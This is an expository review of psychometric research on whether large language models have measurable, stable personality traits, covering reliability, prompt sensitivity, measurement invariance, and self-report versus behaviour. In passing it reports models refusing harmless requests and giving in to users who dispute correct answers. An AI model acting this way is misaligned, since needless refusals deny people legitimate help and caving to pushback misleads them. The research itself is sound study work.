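*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for measurable traits. The team tested 18 models against the standards that psychologists apply to human questionnaires. Calculating correlations requires answers that vary, so the team varied the prompts. They combined 50 short biographies (one includes "I like to remodel homes") with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 versions of each question. Every model answered all 1,250 versions of 419 questions, which came from two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity.

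The table shows the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, and how far it exceeds the average correlation between different traits. Serapio-García and colleagues look for a gap of at least 0.40.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
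| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Base models failed, and larger instruction-tuned models did well. In the better models, the scores also correlated with related tests much as they do in people. For example, more agreeable answers went with less aggressive ones.

The team then used adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely" to ask models to show a trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of 12 models, the questionnaire scores followed the requested level closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. The requested traits also appeared in social media posts that four models, including GPT-4o, wrote in character. Serapio-García and colleagues rate the results as excellent for all four.

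In these tests, however, all the variation comes from prompts given to a single model. The correlation of 0.90 means that when a biography makes GPT-4o answer one questionnaire like an extravert, it answers the other like an extravert too. An actor who played 1,250 roles consistently would get the same result, whether or not the actor was extraverted. The study is therefore good evidence for prompted characters, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than another model.

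Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, offer a likely explanation for the consistency. They gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people to one psychological scale and had the models predict each person's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between scales but exaggerated them. Models seem to have learned which answers go together, so a little information about a character is enough to produce a coherent profile.

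The journal version of Serapio-García and colleagues' study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. According to its abstract, models' style can "mimic" human traits, which is a fair description of the results. The news release from St John's College, Cambridge, uses the same verb in its headline, *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

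### Differences between models

To test for lasting tendencies, researchers have to compare models with each other. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suit language models. Items written for people did not, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models.

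Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so a model's score on one of the four nearly determined its scores on the other three. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that instruction tuning pushes scores towards socially desirable traits. If models differ mainly in how far this training has gone, that would explain the high correlations.

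How serious the 3% is depends on the other 97%. Differences between items would do no harm, because every model answers the same items. If the rest were random variation between single answers, an average of k answers would have a reliability of

0.03k / (1 + 0.03(k − 1)).

That is 0.24 for ten answers and 0.80 for 130, so a long enough test could still rank the models consistently.

But models can rank consistently for reasons other than the trait. Meyer and colleagues found that a preference for one end of the answer scale explained 81–90% of the variation between the models in their study. If the same were true of these models, real trait differences would make up less than 1% of the total variance.

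The same preference can make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and behavioural tasks in which the share of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half. On those with few or none, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96. When half the items were reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items was about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 tests, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the agreement among items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

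Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found both problems in older models. They measured a model's agree bias as its average score on ordinary items minus its average score on reverse-keyed items, after reversing the scores on the reverse-keyed items. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one that always strongly agrees gets 4. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, higher than that of 89% of about a million human respondents, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had 1.5.

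The team also had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters. The items did not form the five groups they form when people answer. On an index of how well the five-trait structure fits, where 0.95 is acceptable, GPT-4 reached 0.58 and Llama 2 reached 0.32, although their alphas were 0.92 and 0.94. The human comparison data, from another questionnaire, reached 0.71, so the standard is severe. Even so, the high alphas are clearly weak evidence that the items measure the intended trait.

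These results seem to contradict those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who also used prompted characters. A difference in analysis may partly explain this, since Serapio-García and colleagues correlated total scores, in which the errors of single items can cancel, while Sühr and colleagues examined the items themselves. Sühr and colleagues also suggest that the longer questionnaire or Google's PaLM models may have given better results.

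Sühr and colleagues explain the problem using measurement invariance. A test is measurement invariant across two groups if members with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores in both. Without this property, a chatbot's 4 can't be compared with a person's 4. The same condition applies to classifiers. A classifier that works on human essays is not measurement invariant between essays and chatbot replies if a chatbot's routine politeness adds half a point to its agreeableness scores.

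### Stability across wordings and situations

A lasting tendency should still appear when the questions are reworded. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this with PERSIST, a set of experiments that collected more than two million responses from 25 open-weight models. They used 250 random question orders and 100 rewordings of each question, usually with random sampling turned off.

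Larger models were more stable, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on single questions when only the order changed. Letting models reason before answering mostly made their answers more variable. Replacing items about human life with equivalents for language models, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" for "Is depressed, blue", did not make the answers more stable.

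A trait score averages several questions, so it moves less than a single answer. If a trait has nine questions and their shifts are unrelated, a standard deviation of 0.3 for each answer becomes 0.1 for the trait score. That is small compared with differences between people but larger than the gaps between some models, such as the 0.03 points separating three GPT models on agreeableness.

Unlike some studies, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles, with personality traits more stable than symptoms of mental illness. It acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and that checking them against behaviour would strengthen the interpretation.

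Lee, Lim and colleagues tried to improve the questions. Their test set, TRAIT, expands 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 short scenarios, each with two answers typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. One scenario is about whether someone who walks to clear their mind should keep inviting friends along. Two psychology professionals judged 200 of the answers as high or low and matched the intended level 97.5% of the time.

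When answering in free text, models refused 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five scenarios, compared with 53.9% of BFI items. Swapping TRAIT's high and low options changed 33.5% of answers, while reversing the BFI's scale changed 62.0%. But rewording changed about as many answers on TRAIT (24.5%) as on the BFI (22.9%). Scenarios therefore reduce refusals and the effect of answer format, but do little to reduce the effect of wording.

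TRAIT has five scenarios for each description of a behaviour, so it also shows how much answers depend on the situation. The table compares the results for agreeableness, pooled over eight models, with those of a coin weighted to land on one side 65% of the time.

| Answers to five related scenarios | Models | Weighted coin |
|---|---|---|
| All five on the same side | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Four on one side, one on the other | 36.4% | 36.1% |
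| Three on one side, two on the other | 51.9% | 51.8% |

The match is nearly exact. On average, the models' answers seem to combine a modest overall lean with a large effect of the particular scenario, though pooling may hide differences between models. A modest lean can still be a lasting tendency. With about 1,000 scenarios per trait, the standard error of a 65% rate is only 1.5 percentage points, which helps explain how Lee, Lim and colleagues could find significant differences between models, such as GPT-4 being more agreeable than GPT-3.5. A profile based on ten prompts is much less precise.

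### Self-description and behaviour

Even a stable self-description may not match what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of stereotyped associations, factual questions that required a confidence rating, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer.

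Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the only model clearly above chance.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Han and colleagues ran a separate regression for each model, using repeated runs under three system prompts and three sampling temperatures. If a model had a perfectly stable trait, its questionnaire scores would vary between runs only by chance, and chance variation can't predict behaviour. Models could therefore still differ in their traits even if scores and behaviour don't correlate within each model. Han and colleagues also pooled the models and again found inconsistent results, but 12 models are few for a pooled analysis.

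The second experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the self-descriptions. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores with all three styles of prompt, but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user on the moral dilemmas. Telling them to show self-control raised their self-control scores but did not reliably change their risk-taking in the card game.

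Each of these tests used one task, and giving in to a user is not the same as being kind. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts can affect other tasks. But these tasks differ from writing posts, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, because a prompt full of personality adjectives easily changes a post's style, and a classifier will detect that change even if the model's decisions stay the same.

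Unsuitable questionnaire items don't fully explain the gap between self-description and behaviour. Contreras built a questionnaire from typical behaviours of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave its 300 items to 25 models 30 times. The questionnaire had five very reliable scales, with alphas of at least 0.93, but the models' self-reports still diverged from their behaviour.

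### Which findings apply to free text

Most of this evidence comes from models that chose among fixed answers, so it applies only partly to classified free text.

A model can only prefer one end of an answer scale when it is given a scale, so Meyer and colleagues' 81–90% can't simply be applied to free replies. Free text has similar problems, because base models can continue a statement in the same spirit and classifiers can favour one label. Question order had an effect in PERSIST because the models answered the questions one after another, with their earlier answers still in the context. Starting a new conversation for every prompt removes this effect.

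Sensitivity to rewording probably carries over from ticked answers to free replies, since a prompt affects a free reply at least as directly as a ticked option. It could be stronger or weaker in free replies. A small change in wording can move a ticked answer from 3 to 4 and may leave the tone of a paragraph much the same, but it can also change the paragraph's subject entirely.

Traits are likely to merge here too, and a classifier may make this worse because polite wording can raise several scores at once. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the open answers also did not separate into five traits.

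Whether the gap between self-description and behaviour carries over to free text depends on the prompts. Free answers to questions about the model itself are still self-descriptions, but a reply to an ordinary request, such as one for weekend ideas, is a sample of behaviour. This is the main advantage of free text, and studies that use questionnaire statements as prompts lose much of it. Even with ordinary requests, how a model gives advice may predict little about how it behaves when it plays a game or corrects a user.

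### Why agreement between raters is not enough

Raters may agree on a score that reflects the prompt rather than a lasting trait of the model. Suppose three people and a classifier all give a model's replies 4.5 for agreeableness when the system prompt includes an instruction to be warm, and 3.2 when the system prompt is neutral. The raters agree perfectly in both cases, but neither score alone can be taken as the model's lasting level of agreeableness.

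Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found that text scores barely correlated with survey answers in their study of submissions to the European Commission. They point out that the two measured different things. The language model rated how prominently a text voiced a concern, while respondents reported in the survey how strongly they felt it. The text scores can't substitute for the survey, but they might be the better measure for a study of public communication.

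Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's advice also applies to trait scores. Researchers should first check whether a text score and its comparison measure refer to the same quantity, and then whether their disagreements follow a pattern. If a classifier's scores were higher than observers' ratings only for models from one company, that company's house style would be a likely cause.

### Tests for a free-text trait score

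To support a claim about a lasting tendency, a trait score should first be stable over prompts. Let m be the variance of the models' true average scores, i the variance that arises because models react differently to particular prompts, and e the variance between repeated replies. With k prompts and r replies to each, the reliability of the differences between models is

m / (m + i/k + e/(k × r)).

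If the standard deviations are 0.2 points between models, 0.4 for their reactions to prompts and 0.5 between repeated replies, ten prompts with 30 replies each give a reliability of 0.70. Sixty prompts with five replies each give 0.92, with the same total of 300 replies. A simple check is to split the prompts into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the results. The halves should contain different kinds of task, such as advice in one and storytelling in the other, or the check will show only that similar prompts get similar replies. Repeating the check under several system prompts would help separate the model's tendency from a prompted character.

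The score should also agree with results from a different method, such as ratings by people who have talked with the model, or scores based on replies to another kind of material. *GenPT*, for example, adapts projective tests such as the Rorschach inkblots and uses newly generated material to reduce the risk that it appeared in the models' training data. A second classifier reading the same replies doesn't count as a different method, because any effect of the prompts on those replies would influence both classifiers.

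Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they measure a trait unless they also distinguish it from other traits. The following made-up correlations across models compare a classifier's scores with human observers' ratings.

| Classifier's score | Observers' extraversion rating | Observers' agreeableness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The correlations for the same trait, 0.55 and 0.56, are only slightly higher than those for different traits, so the classifier and the observers may agree only about how friendly each model is. Some evidence suggests that zero-shot raters confuse traits in this way. When Lee, Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 120 items of a Big Five questionnaire without any examples, it correctly judged every item as high or low but named the right trait for only 55%.

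The hardest test is whether the scores predict behaviour in a different task. Jung and colleagues paired a questionnaire on sexism with a task in which sexism could do real harm, writing reference letters. For a free-text score, researchers could measure agreeableness in everyday advice and count how often each model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They should choose the task and the expected direction in advance, and check that the score predicts the behaviour better than simple measures such as reply length or the number of compliments.

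Such a study needs about 47 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from the same family share much of their training and are not independent, so even Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models, which come from 49 families, may provide little more information than 49 independent models would.
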